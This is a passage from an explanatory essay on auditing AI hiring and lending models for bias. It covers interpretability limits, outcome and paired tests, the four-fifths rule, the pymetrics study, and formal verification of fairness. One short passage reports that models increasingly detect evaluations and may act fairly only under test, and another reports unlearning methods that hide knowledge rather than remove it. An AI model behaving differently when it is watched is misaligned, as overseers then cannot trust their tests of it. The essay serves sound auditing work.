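| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

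Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting the bias. This seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups differ by 11 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one increases the average by only 5.5 points. The gap between men and women was generally smaller, so correcting both gaps would hardly explain a rise of 13.5 points. The edit probably changed something else about how the model judged CVs. MMLU does not test hiring, so its scores cannot show whether the new decisions were better or worse.

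Paired tests that changed the names on CVs revealed the 11-point gap in Mistral Small, and later showed that editing the model had closed most of it. Karvonen and Marks used the model's internals to make that edit. They also tried to use internals to detect bias, by checking whether models that seemed fair in simple tests already had internal signals of the bias that realistic details would bring out. They found a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many possible ways to run the analysis. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

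Closing the gap does not prove that the model has lost all information about race, because other directions, or combinations of them, may still carry it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) checks more directly by training a new classifier to recover the sensitive attribute from the edited activations. Success shows that the information is still there, but failure does not prove it is gone, because a better classifier might recover it. Caution is also warranted because Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for removing dangerous knowledge from models appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

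### How complete is the internal picture?

Ideally, an auditor could read a model's activations and see whether a candidate's sex influenced the verdict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested how well current tools support that kind of inference, though not on bias in particular. They collected unexpected behaviour by two open models and measured which changes to the prompt stopped it. They then asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the effect of each change from the transcript, with or without access to one of three tools that describe what a model's activations represent. None of the tools improved its predictions.

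The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. One tool's output contained an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. In hiring, a readout might show that the model represents the candidate as a woman and is about to reject her, but not whether one led to the other. The same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviour that researchers planted through extra training. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviour is easier to find because it shows up in the activations as something foreign to the prompt.

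Other researchers are more hopeful about understanding models in full. They study neurons, the units within a layer that respond to patterns in the text and change the activations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata disputed the common view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. In preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

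Research at Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. It also found that a model's knowledge of a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

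Researchers still disagree about how much of a model anyone can follow this way. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, presents neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies that this share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons that matter rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is far more pessimistic, estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models (quoted in *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review).

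Even the optimistic figures do not measure bias. A neuron that responds to women's names has one clear function, and a model needs something like it to write "she" in the right place. It matters for bias only if its activity changes the recommendation, which may depend on many other neurons, each of which seems harmless when described alone. The unexplained neurons matter too, since 2 to 4 per cent of a million would be 20,000 to 40,000, and a gap of a few points could arise among them.

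The best current reason to examine a model's internal workings is that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, so a model that treats people equally in a test may not do so in use. Karvonen and Marks point out that this makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is unbiased or merely complies during tests.

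## What can testing show without any explanation?

Testing compares a model's decisions and doesn't require knowing how the model reached them. Outcome tests compare decisions or errors across groups of cases. Paired tests, such as the ones that changed the names on CVs, compare decisions on two versions of the same case. Both work on models that are opaque because they are complex or secret, and researchers also use both on human decision-makers. Outcome tests on decisions a model made in real use largely avoid the problem of models behaving differently when they detect an evaluation.

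### How an outcome test works

The lender in the loan example could run an outcome test like this:

1. Choose the groups, the measure and the largest acceptable gap.
2. Draw a random sample of past applicants from each group.
3. Subtract one group's approval rate from the other's.
4. Calculate how far the result could be off by chance.

For two groups of n applicants each, with approval rates near one half, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is about

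1.96 × √(0.5/n).

Each group's rate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/n = 0.25/n, and the variance of the gap is the sum of the two. The standard deviation is the square root of that sum, and 95 per cent of samples give a gap within 1.96 standard deviations of the true one. This margin is 7 percentage points with 400 applicants per group and 1.4 points with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many applicants.

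Suppose the lender samples 400 applicants from each group and finds a gap of 5 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 2 points in favour of group B to 12 points in favour of group A, so the lender can neither establish a gap nor rule one out. A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the sample was small, though people often treat it as a clean result. To certify that the gap is below 2 points, the lender needs the whole range to be below 2 points, which takes about 4,800 applicants per group even if the sample shows no gap.

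The four-fifths rule, as researchers and US regulators use it in hiring, combines the size of a disparity with a check for chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply it in the form set out by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. A selection process has adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the following number is at least 1.96:

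z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group with the highest rate, s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% and 60% | 0.75 | 1.7 | No |
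| 1,000 | 80% and 60% | 0.75 | 9.8 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 80% and 70% | 0.88 | 51.6 | No |

With only 30 applicants per group, a large gap between the groups passes the rule because it could be due to chance. With 100,000 per group, chance cannot explain a gap of 10 percentage points, but the gap still passes because the rule allows gaps of that size. The rule was a way to decide which employers deserve scrutiny, and a process that passes may still treat the groups quite differently.

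### How a paired test works

In a paired test, the tester assigns the sign of group membership instead of observing who belongs to which group:

1. Draw applications at random from those the model handles.
2. Write two versions of each that differ only in the sign, such as a first name.
3. Run the model on both versions.
4. Count the pairs that got different decisions, and note which version did better.

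Suppose a tester runs n pairs and no decision changes. If the true rate of changed decisions is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 pairs with no change, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 changed decisions in a million applications. Lowering the limit to ten in a million would take 300,000 pairs, which is feasible for a loan model but not for a human loan officer.

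If some decisions change, a paired test can detect a much smaller gap than an outcome test with the same number of applications. Suppose a test of 2,000 pairs finds 60 changed decisions, 42 in favour of the group A version and 18 in favour of the group B version. The net gap is 24 in 2,000, or 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. An outcome test on 2,000 applicants from each group would have a margin of 3.1 points and would probably not detect the gap. The paired test is more precise because both versions in a pair have the same income, debts and repayment history, so differences between applicants cannot add noise to the result.

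The total of 60 changed decisions matters as well as the net gap. If 30 decisions had changed in each direction, the approval rates would have been equal, but the decisions for 3 per cent of applicants would still have depended on the detail indicating their group. If a language model's answers vary between runs, the tester also has to run identical versions of the applications twice to find out how many decisions change by chance.

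The method is older than machine learning. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names to CVs and sent them to employers. CVs with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks, and a better CV raised the chance of a callback more for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. The researchers showed that employers discriminated, and they did so without explaining how a recruiter's mind works.

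### Can a tester change race or sex alone?

A paired test assumes that the tester can change a person's apparent race or sex and hold everything else constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption rests on a mistaken view of what race and sex are. They mainly criticize causal diagrams, in which arrows run from sex to its supposed effects, but they think the same mistake affects most interpretations of tests with matched CVs.

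One of their examples is religion. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it, so a researcher who tried to measure the effect of Catholicism while holding that belief constant would no longer be studying Catholicism. They argue that sex is similar. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, so nobody can remove it to isolate "sex on its own".

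They also argue that a test stripping away everything about sex except the bodily trait would remove what makes sex discrimination especially wrong. If an admissions officer rejected people with attached earlobes, it would be irrational and unkind, but it would lack the special wrong of sex discrimination because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no worse than rejecting people for their earlobes.

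In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experimenters can work around the practical limits of changing only a candidate's race, but argues that the method fails because it has to treat race as something much simpler than it is. For example, a tester might change the name on a CV from "Jamal" to "Greg" but leave the degree from Howard, a historically Black university. A Howard degree may suggest something different about a White candidate, so the two versions differ in more than the name.

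A common reply is that such tests measure the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among causal inference researchers. Weinberger replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many experiments change a signal of race and do not need to change race itself. However, what counts as a signal of race is partly a question about society and about what makes discrimination wrong.

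Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed and still defend the tests. They compare race to a colour. If a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it pecked because the object was crimson, and also because it was red. Redness is still a cause, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its exact shade. Similarly, they treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level features, which may include names, schools and neighbourhoods. Changing race means changing some of those features, as an experimenter does by changing the name on a CV. The tester has to state which features belong to race and which are separate from it, and others can then dispute the list.

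The reply seems enough to defend a finding of bias. If a lender refuses "Jamal" and approves "Greg" on otherwise identical applications, it has a problem whatever the correct theory of race. A finding of no bias is more vulnerable to the objection. A model might ignore first names and still mark down Howard graduates, in which case it would pass a test that changed only names. Testers can address this by running several tests that change different sets of features, as Karvonen and Marks did when they used alumni networks instead of names, and by reporting which features they changed.

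*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) applies the objection to counterfactual explanations as well as to fairness tests. To tell a defendant that the prediction would have been more favorable if he had been White, someone has to decide what else about him would have been different.

### Four million job applications

The largest outcome test of hiring algorithms in real use concerns pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information from the paper but not to block or change its findings.

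Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and in the study a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, 42 per cent of applications were not recommended. The researchers had no data on final hiring decisions, but they think employers very probably rejected these applicants, since an average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read.

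Pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants across all positions combined. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and researchers at pymetrics had reported a similar result. But US guidelines call for assessing each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions individually, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test, or 10.62 per cent.

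| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 | 0.8% |

The 82 positions drew 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black candidates, and 30.70 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. These shares are probably high partly because a significance test detects a disparity more easily in a position with many applicants. Some smaller positions may have had disparities that the test could not confirm. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone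 forward.

These figures allow for the number of tests. If none of the 772 positions had a real disparity, a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm could still flag about 39 of them. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard so that no more than about 5 per cent of the flagged positions should be false alarms. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions. They note that this higher figure may matter just as much in law, since the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer.

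#### How pooling hid the disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 0.94 |

The finance job clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but the warehouse job has four times as many applicants and dilutes the disparity in the combined results. The researchers use a starker example in Stanford HAI's general-audience article *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, where a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse work, rejects them for finance, and so appears neutral overall. Dilution seems closer to what happened at pymetrics, because only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants.

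Pooling can also create a disparity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate schools in the 1970s admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones, an impact ratio just under 0.8. The gap vanished within departments. It appeared in the pooled figures because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The choice between pooled and separate figures is partly a question of values. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not think the departmental figures clear the university, because the pressures that steer women away from some departments are part of what they mean by sex. For hiring, the guidelines require separate figures for each job, although the official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to merge the data of a vendor's clients.

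#### What the vendor and its auditors had checked

The company had tried to prevent such disparities. pymetrics (2023) said in a white paper that it debiased every algorithm to comply with the EEOC's rules. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the process in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. For each new model, pymetrics assembled a test group of typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity, with equal numbers from each protected group. It then searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias. If no model passed the four-fifths rule on the test group, pymetrics did not deploy one.

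Wilson and colleagues checked whether the software did this. They read the source code, analysed data and looked for ways an employee could bypass the check, by accident or on purpose. They concluded that pymetrics kept its promise and had adequate safeguards. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Wilson's team inspected seven models, and pymetrics funded the work. Four of the eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the outside auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results.

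Nobody has established why models that passed this check went on to have adverse impact. A likely reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from a balanced sample of past players. Chance may also have contributed. If a test group of 10,000 is split evenly among five ethnic groups, each has 2,000 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups' selection rates is about 3 percentage points. A model that passed with selection rates of 50 and 41 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.82, could have a true ratio of 0.76. A search that stops when a model passes will also tend to select models that did well in the test partly by chance.

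The auditors had better access than most people who rely on explanations. Wilson and colleagues write that they did not need LIME or SHAP because they had the code and training data, and pymetrics used interpretable models. Their audit covered only the company's promises about tests before deployment, so they cannot be blamed for missing what happened later. Still, counting recommendations for each job revealed the disparities, which access to interpretable models had not done.

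#### What the study leaves open

The study shows a disparity but not its cause, because Bommasani and colleagues did not analyse which games or features produced the gaps. They also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could compare selection rates but not error rates. In the United States, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not show that an employer broke the law. The researchers also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same purpose.

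For the same reason, the Stanford HAI article goes too far in stating that these tools increase racial bias. Showing an increase would require knowing how the same employers would have chosen without the tools. The closest comparison in the paper is an experiment by Kline and co-authors (2022), who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. But it measured callbacks for entry-level jobs, and some of those employers may have used algorithms too.

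An explanation would be useful at this point to show whether the game features behind a gap were related to the job. If pymetrics then changed the model, it would have to repeat the outcome test to find out whether the change had worked.

### Too many groups to check

A model can pass every test on race and every test on sex and still be biased against a group defined by both. Suppose a lender's model approves 80 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women in racial group A, and 40 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women in racial group B. If these four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 60 per cent for men, for women, for group A and for group B.

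In the pymetrics data, only 0.56 per cent of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women. When applicants were compared with the most selected combination of race and sex, 43.84 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35.43 per cent. Part of the increase over the 25.87 per cent for all Black applicants may come from the comparison itself, since the highest selection rate among many small groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few large ones. Bommasani and colleagues interpret the results as similar to the disparities by race, regardless of sex.

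Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 groups, and with that many it is hard to separate real gaps from chance. At the usual 5 per cent standard, about 2,950 groups would show a statistically significant gap even if the lender treated everyone alike. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which raises the required z from 1.96 to about 4.9 and makes every margin of error two and a half times as wide.

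Whether the lender can accept that depends on the size of the group. Suppose the lender has 100,000 applicants, and each of ten independent attributes applies to half of them. A group defined by two attributes has about 25,000 members, and the lender can detect a gap of about 2 points between them and everyone else. A group defined by all ten has about 98 members, and the gap would have to be about 25 points for the lender to detect it. So testing can cover pairs of attributes well, but a guarantee for every combination would be too weak to be very useful.

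With more attributes, even listing the groups becomes impractical. Kearns and co-authors (2018) proved that finding a mistreated subgroup among very many is, in the worst case, as hard as a general learning problem for which no efficient method is known. They also found that ordinary machine-learning software often finds such subgroups well in practice. An auditor trains a second model to predict, from people's attributes, whom the first model treats badly, and can then investigate the subgroups it identifies. If the search finds none, that is weaker evidence, because a better search might have found one.

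Someone who reads a model's rules can notice, without testing thousands of groups, that one rule affects older women with part-time jobs, for example. But if only 98 such women have applied, the explanation does not make the estimate of the model's error rate for them more precise.

### Biases that nobody has listed

As with the rule about employment gaps, Bommasani and colleagues found the pymetrics disparities without having to guess which game would disadvantage Black applicants.

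Tests can also look for unfairness unrelated to protected groups. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that people who applied to several employers might be rejected by all of them because the same vendor screened them each time. They linked each person's applications and found that 4 per cent of those who had applied to ten positions were recommended for none, more than the positions' separate rejection rates would produce by chance. Only 522 people had applied to exactly ten, so the figure is based on about 20 people, but the excess appeared at every number of applications they examined. In the data from Kline and co-authors, where no single vendor screened everyone, rejections matched what chance would produce.

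The researchers then asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs those applicants had never applied for. Of the 939 applicants with usable results, even the least successful was recommended by 52 models. So the people whom every employer turned down were suitable for some jobs. Nobody could run this experiment on human recruiters, and the researchers only needed to be able to run the models, without understanding how they work.

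However, the researchers had argued in earlier work that shared algorithms might shut the same people out everywhere, so they knew what to look for, and they knew which records to link. If an employer's system rejected everyone who failed to mention floor-buffing, comparisons by race, sex or number of applications might not reveal it. A broader search could compare success rates for every word in the applications, and "buffing" would probably stand out. But this search covers only recorded information, and it produces a long list of differences, most of them harmless. Someone has to judge which are unfair, much as a reviewer has to judge an explanation.

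### When nobody has recorded race or sex

Outcome tests require data on which group each person belongs to, and those data are often missing. About 60 per cent of applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. The company had told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75 per cent of players completed its demographic survey. Employers decide whether pymetrics can ask for this information, which may explain much of the difference. Because of the missing data, Bommasani and colleagues could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

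They expect their figures to understate the total harm, because some of the missing applicants must also have applied to positions with adverse impact, and some untested positions must have had it. They are probably right about the number of people affected. The rates are less certain, because people who state their race may do better or worse than those who do not. If 40 per cent of a group state their race and the model recommends half of them, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if the model recommends none of the others, to 80 per cent, if it recommends all of them. The true rate is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the margin of error from sampling does not include this uncertainty.

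Some auditors estimate the missing attribute, for instance from names and addresses. Bommasani and colleagues did not, and they had no names. Errors in such estimates usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, and the groups are equally large. If the estimate wrongly places a random fifth of each group in the other, the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this, but the errors may not be random. People whose names or addresses are typical of their group may also be the ones the model treats differently.

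Madsen and colleagues see an advantage for explanations here, because explanations often do not depend on protected attributes. Much of the world heavily regulates the collection and use of these attributes, and practitioners often find them very hard to obtain.

Their example of the women's chess club works because the word "woman" names the group. For most proxies, the reviewer has to know how the input relates to group membership, and that knowledge is itself a kind of data. Sometimes it is public, such as census data on who lives in which postcode, and sometimes it is common knowledge, which may be out of date or wrong. For the pymetrics games, it is neither. An explanation might correctly show that a model rewards fast processing and a taste for risk, but a reviewer could not tell from this whether the model puts Black applicants at a disadvantage. To find out, someone would have to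 compare how Black and White players perform in the games, which requires the data that were missing.

Explanations therefore reduce the data needed to investigate bias when the link between an input and a group is obvious or already published. In those cases, they can identify a possible source of bias that an outcome test could not. They cannot show that a model is unbiased, because a list of inputs with no obvious proxy for a group may still contain a hidden one.

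A paired test needs no records of applicants' race or sex, because the tester chooses the name or other cue to race or sex that appears in the application. This works for models that read CVs or letters, but not for the pymetrics models, since a record of someone's game-play has no name to change. To test those models, a tester can recruit volunteers who state their race, have them play the games and run the models on the results. A few thousand volunteers would be enough to measure a gap to within about 3 points. But volunteers are not the people who apply for a given job, and the test group that pymetrics used to approve its models had the same weakness.

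The most direct solution is to ask real applicants their race and keep the answers from whoever makes the decisions. Employers have a reason not to ask, because an outcome test cannot find adverse impact in a company that has no record of its applicants' race. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results may discourage companies from collecting this data or sharing it with researchers, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access.

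## Can a bias be proved absent, and does the proof still hold in use?

Testing covers only a sample of possible applications, so it may miss biased decisions in the rest. For some models and some kinds of bias, software can check every possible application. This provides a proof, the strongest of the three grades of guarantee, without anyone having to understand how the model works.

### Checking every possible application

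Direct disparate treatment is the easiest bias to put in a form that software can check. Let p be an applicant's protected attribute, n everything else on the application and f(p, n) the decision. The model has the flip property if

f(p, n) = f(p′, n) for every p, p′ and n,

so that changing the protected attribute alone never changes the decision. Computer scientists usually call this individual fairness. One counterexample, a pair of applications that differ only in p and get different decisions, is enough to disprove it.

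Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, turn the search for a counterexample into a single yes-or-no question. They join two copies of the model and give both the same n, but give one p and the other p′. The joint model outputs 1 if the two decisions differ. They prove that the original model lacks the flip property exactly when some valid input makes the joint model output 1.

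There are usually too many inputs to try one by one, so a verifier has to reason about many at once. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, do this for neural networks. Each neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A solver (a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist) may have to consider both cases for every neuron, which makes up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. Fairify reduces the work as follows:

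1. Divide the possible applications into blocks, for example people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week.
2. Within each block, find the neurons that always output zero and remove them.
3. Give the solver two copies of the smaller network and have it look for a counterexample.
4. Record a counterexample, a proof for that block, or no answer if time runs out.

The model has the flip property only if every block ends in a proof.

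Biswas and Rajan tried this on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, which predicted people's income, credit risk or response to a bank's marketing. The solver alone settled only one in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 within 30 minutes each and three more when it had an hour. It found a counterexample in all 22 and did not prove the flip property for any network. One counterexample was a pair of 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week and differed only in the protected attribute. A proof for all inputs has to cover even such unlikely people, so a network can fail without having treated any real applicant differently.

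*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses a faster method that tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. In its example, a hiring network receives an applicant's interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and years of experience from 0 to 5, which makes 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. The ranges for all 30 pairs together are too wide to show whether each pair gets the same decision, so the tool splits the pairs by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the network's output must lie between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Any output above zero is a positive decision, so this proves that both applicants in each of these 12 pairs get the same decision. The tool then keeps splitting the remaining pairs.

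FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tried, but it also proved that the decision would not change for between 19.1 and 99.8 per cent of possible applications, depending on the network. The table shows four of the networks.

| Prediction and protected attribute | Hidden neurons | Share proved by Fairify | Share proved by FairQuant | FairQuant's run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
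| Credit risk, age | 124 | 0% | 99.8% | 1.2 seconds |
| Response to marketing, age | 300 | 3.7% | 87.0% | 71 seconds |
| Income, sex | 128 | 0% | 19.1% | 4 minutes |
| Rearrest, race | 10,000 | 0% | 97.6% | 101 seconds |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because the published counts imply that this network can receive only about 625 different pairs, few enough to run through the model one by one. The credit data allow more than 435 trillion possible applicants. The percentages also give every possible application equal weight, so 97.6 per cent of possible applications may not cover 97.6 per cent of the people who apply.

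Developers can also use a verifier to repair a network. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) adjust a network until they can prove the flip property for each of 100 chosen people. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. Among 100,000 random inputs, the share with a counterexample fell from 4.79 to 0.33 per cent. The proof covers only the 100 chosen people, so the improvement for everyone else was measured in tests rather than proved.

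Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for a proof that covers everyone. They start with a network that is not yet accurate, for which a verifier can easily prove the flip property, then train it with updates that they prove will preserve the property.

### A proof is worth only as much as its property

A simpler way to get the flip property is never to give the model the protected attribute. The decision then cannot depend on it, and the proof takes one line. Amsterdam's Smart Check had the flip property for nationality and gender, yet it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

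A verifier can check a stricter property by letting other inputs change along with the protected attribute. Biswas and Rajan asked whether a decision could differ between two people of different races who might also differ in marital status. A lender could do the same with postcode and prove that neither the protected attribute nor postcode ever affects a decision. But someone first has to suspect postcode, and an explanation might prompt that suspicion. The property can also be too strict. If it allows even small differences in income, every useful loan model that relies on income will fail, because some applicants just above the approval threshold will differ only slightly in income from others just below it.

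Some of the pairs that a verifier considers could never exist, and Cooper and Bousdira (2026) show in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* that these can produce false alarms. In one example, a company records sex as two yes-or-no entries, "male" and "female", and a model awards a bonus to anyone who has met their goals and has a "yes" in either entry. If a verifier changes a man's "male" entry to "no" and leaves "female" at "no", the bonus disappears, which looks like a counterexample. But every employee in the example is one or the other, so among real employees the bonus depends only on goals.

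Telling the verifier to ignore impossible people solves this problem but can hide bias. Suppose only women can take three months of parental leave, and a model refuses a bonus to all women. A woman who has taken the leave has no possible male counterpart, so no valid pair can show that the model refused her because of her sex. If the other inputs together always reveal the protected attribute, no two valid applications differ in that attribute alone, so even a model that refuses everyone in group B has the flip property.

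Cooper and Bousdira therefore define bias using explanations in a strict logical sense, called sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of entries that guarantees the decision whatever the other entries are. They discard any reason that covers only some of the cases another reason covers, and call a decision fair if at least one remaining reason leaves out the protected attribute. For the woman refused a bonus, the only remaining reason is that she is female, so the decision is unfair. This definition depends on explanations, but software can find and check them without anyone reading them.

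The better definition may be slow to check. Cooper and Bousdira prove that checking the flip property among valid inputs is coNP-complete, so existing solvers can attempt it, but no known method is fast in every case. Checking their own definition may be harder still.

### Proofs about groups, and about language models

A proof about approval rates has to assume a distribution of applicants. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) presents an algorithm that calculates guaranteed limits on a probability by splitting the possible inputs into smaller and smaller regions. If the algorithm showed that the lender's approval rate was between 61 and 63 per cent for group A and between 58 and 60 per cent for group B, that would prove a gap of 1 to 5 percentage points, but only for applicants who follow the assumed distribution.

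Large language models are far too big for these verifiers, and nobody can list every prompt they might receive, so certificates for them are statistical bounds. *Lumos* (2025) describes a method that adds the same random passage to two prompts that differ only in an attribute such as a person's sex, then has another model judge whether the responses agree. The result applies to prompts generated in that way. *COFT* (2026) describes a method that changes how a model writes its answer by comparing each prompt with a version that masks the protected attribute. The method gives a statistical guarantee for each step of the answer if new prompts resemble those used to set it up. The paper warns against mistaking this guarantee for "total immunity from bias".

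### Training that returns a model only if it passes

Thomas and co-authors (2019) build a statistical bound into the training itself. The user chooses a measure of bias g, on which any value above zero is unacceptable, and a tolerated error probability δ. The training algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

If a lender will accept a gap in approval rates of up to 5 percentage points, g is the size of the gap minus 0.05. The algorithm works in four steps:

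1. Split the past records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate model that is accurate and seems likely to pass.
3. Run the candidate on the second part and calculate an upper limit on its true gap.
4. Return the model if the limit is within 5 points. Otherwise, return no model and report that there is no solution.

Suppose δ is 5 per cent and the lender has held back n applicants from each group. One standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of

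√(ln(1/δ) / n)

to the gap in the held-back data. With 1,000 applicants per group, the margin is 5.5 points, so the algorithm would reject even a model with no gap in those data. With 10,000, it is 1.7 points, and the algorithm returns any candidate whose measured gap is below about 3.3 points.

The promise limits how often the procedure returns an unfair model, but it doesn't give the chance that a returned model is fair. If every candidate the lender could train had a true gap above 5 points, up to 5 per cent of runs could still return a model, and all of those models would be unfair. Repeated attempts also increase the risk. Over 20 runs with fresh data each time, the chance of getting at least one unfair model could reach 64 per cent. If the lender keeps adjusting the model and testing it on the same held-back records, the promise no longer holds. An auditor should therefore ask how many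 times the lender tried.

The calculation also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the held-back ones. Giguere and co-authors (2022) extended the method to cases where the mix of groups changes, such as when more young people apply. But the people within each group must still resemble earlier applicants from that group.

### Access is not explanation

Fairify and FairQuant need the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Casper and co-authors (2024) argue more broadly that a rigorous audit requires more than sending queries to a model and reading its answers. An auditor with the parameters can search for failures more effectively, and one with the training data and documentation can check how the developer built the model. None of this requires a person to understand the model; a solver, for example, uses every neuron's weights without explaining what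 any neuron does.

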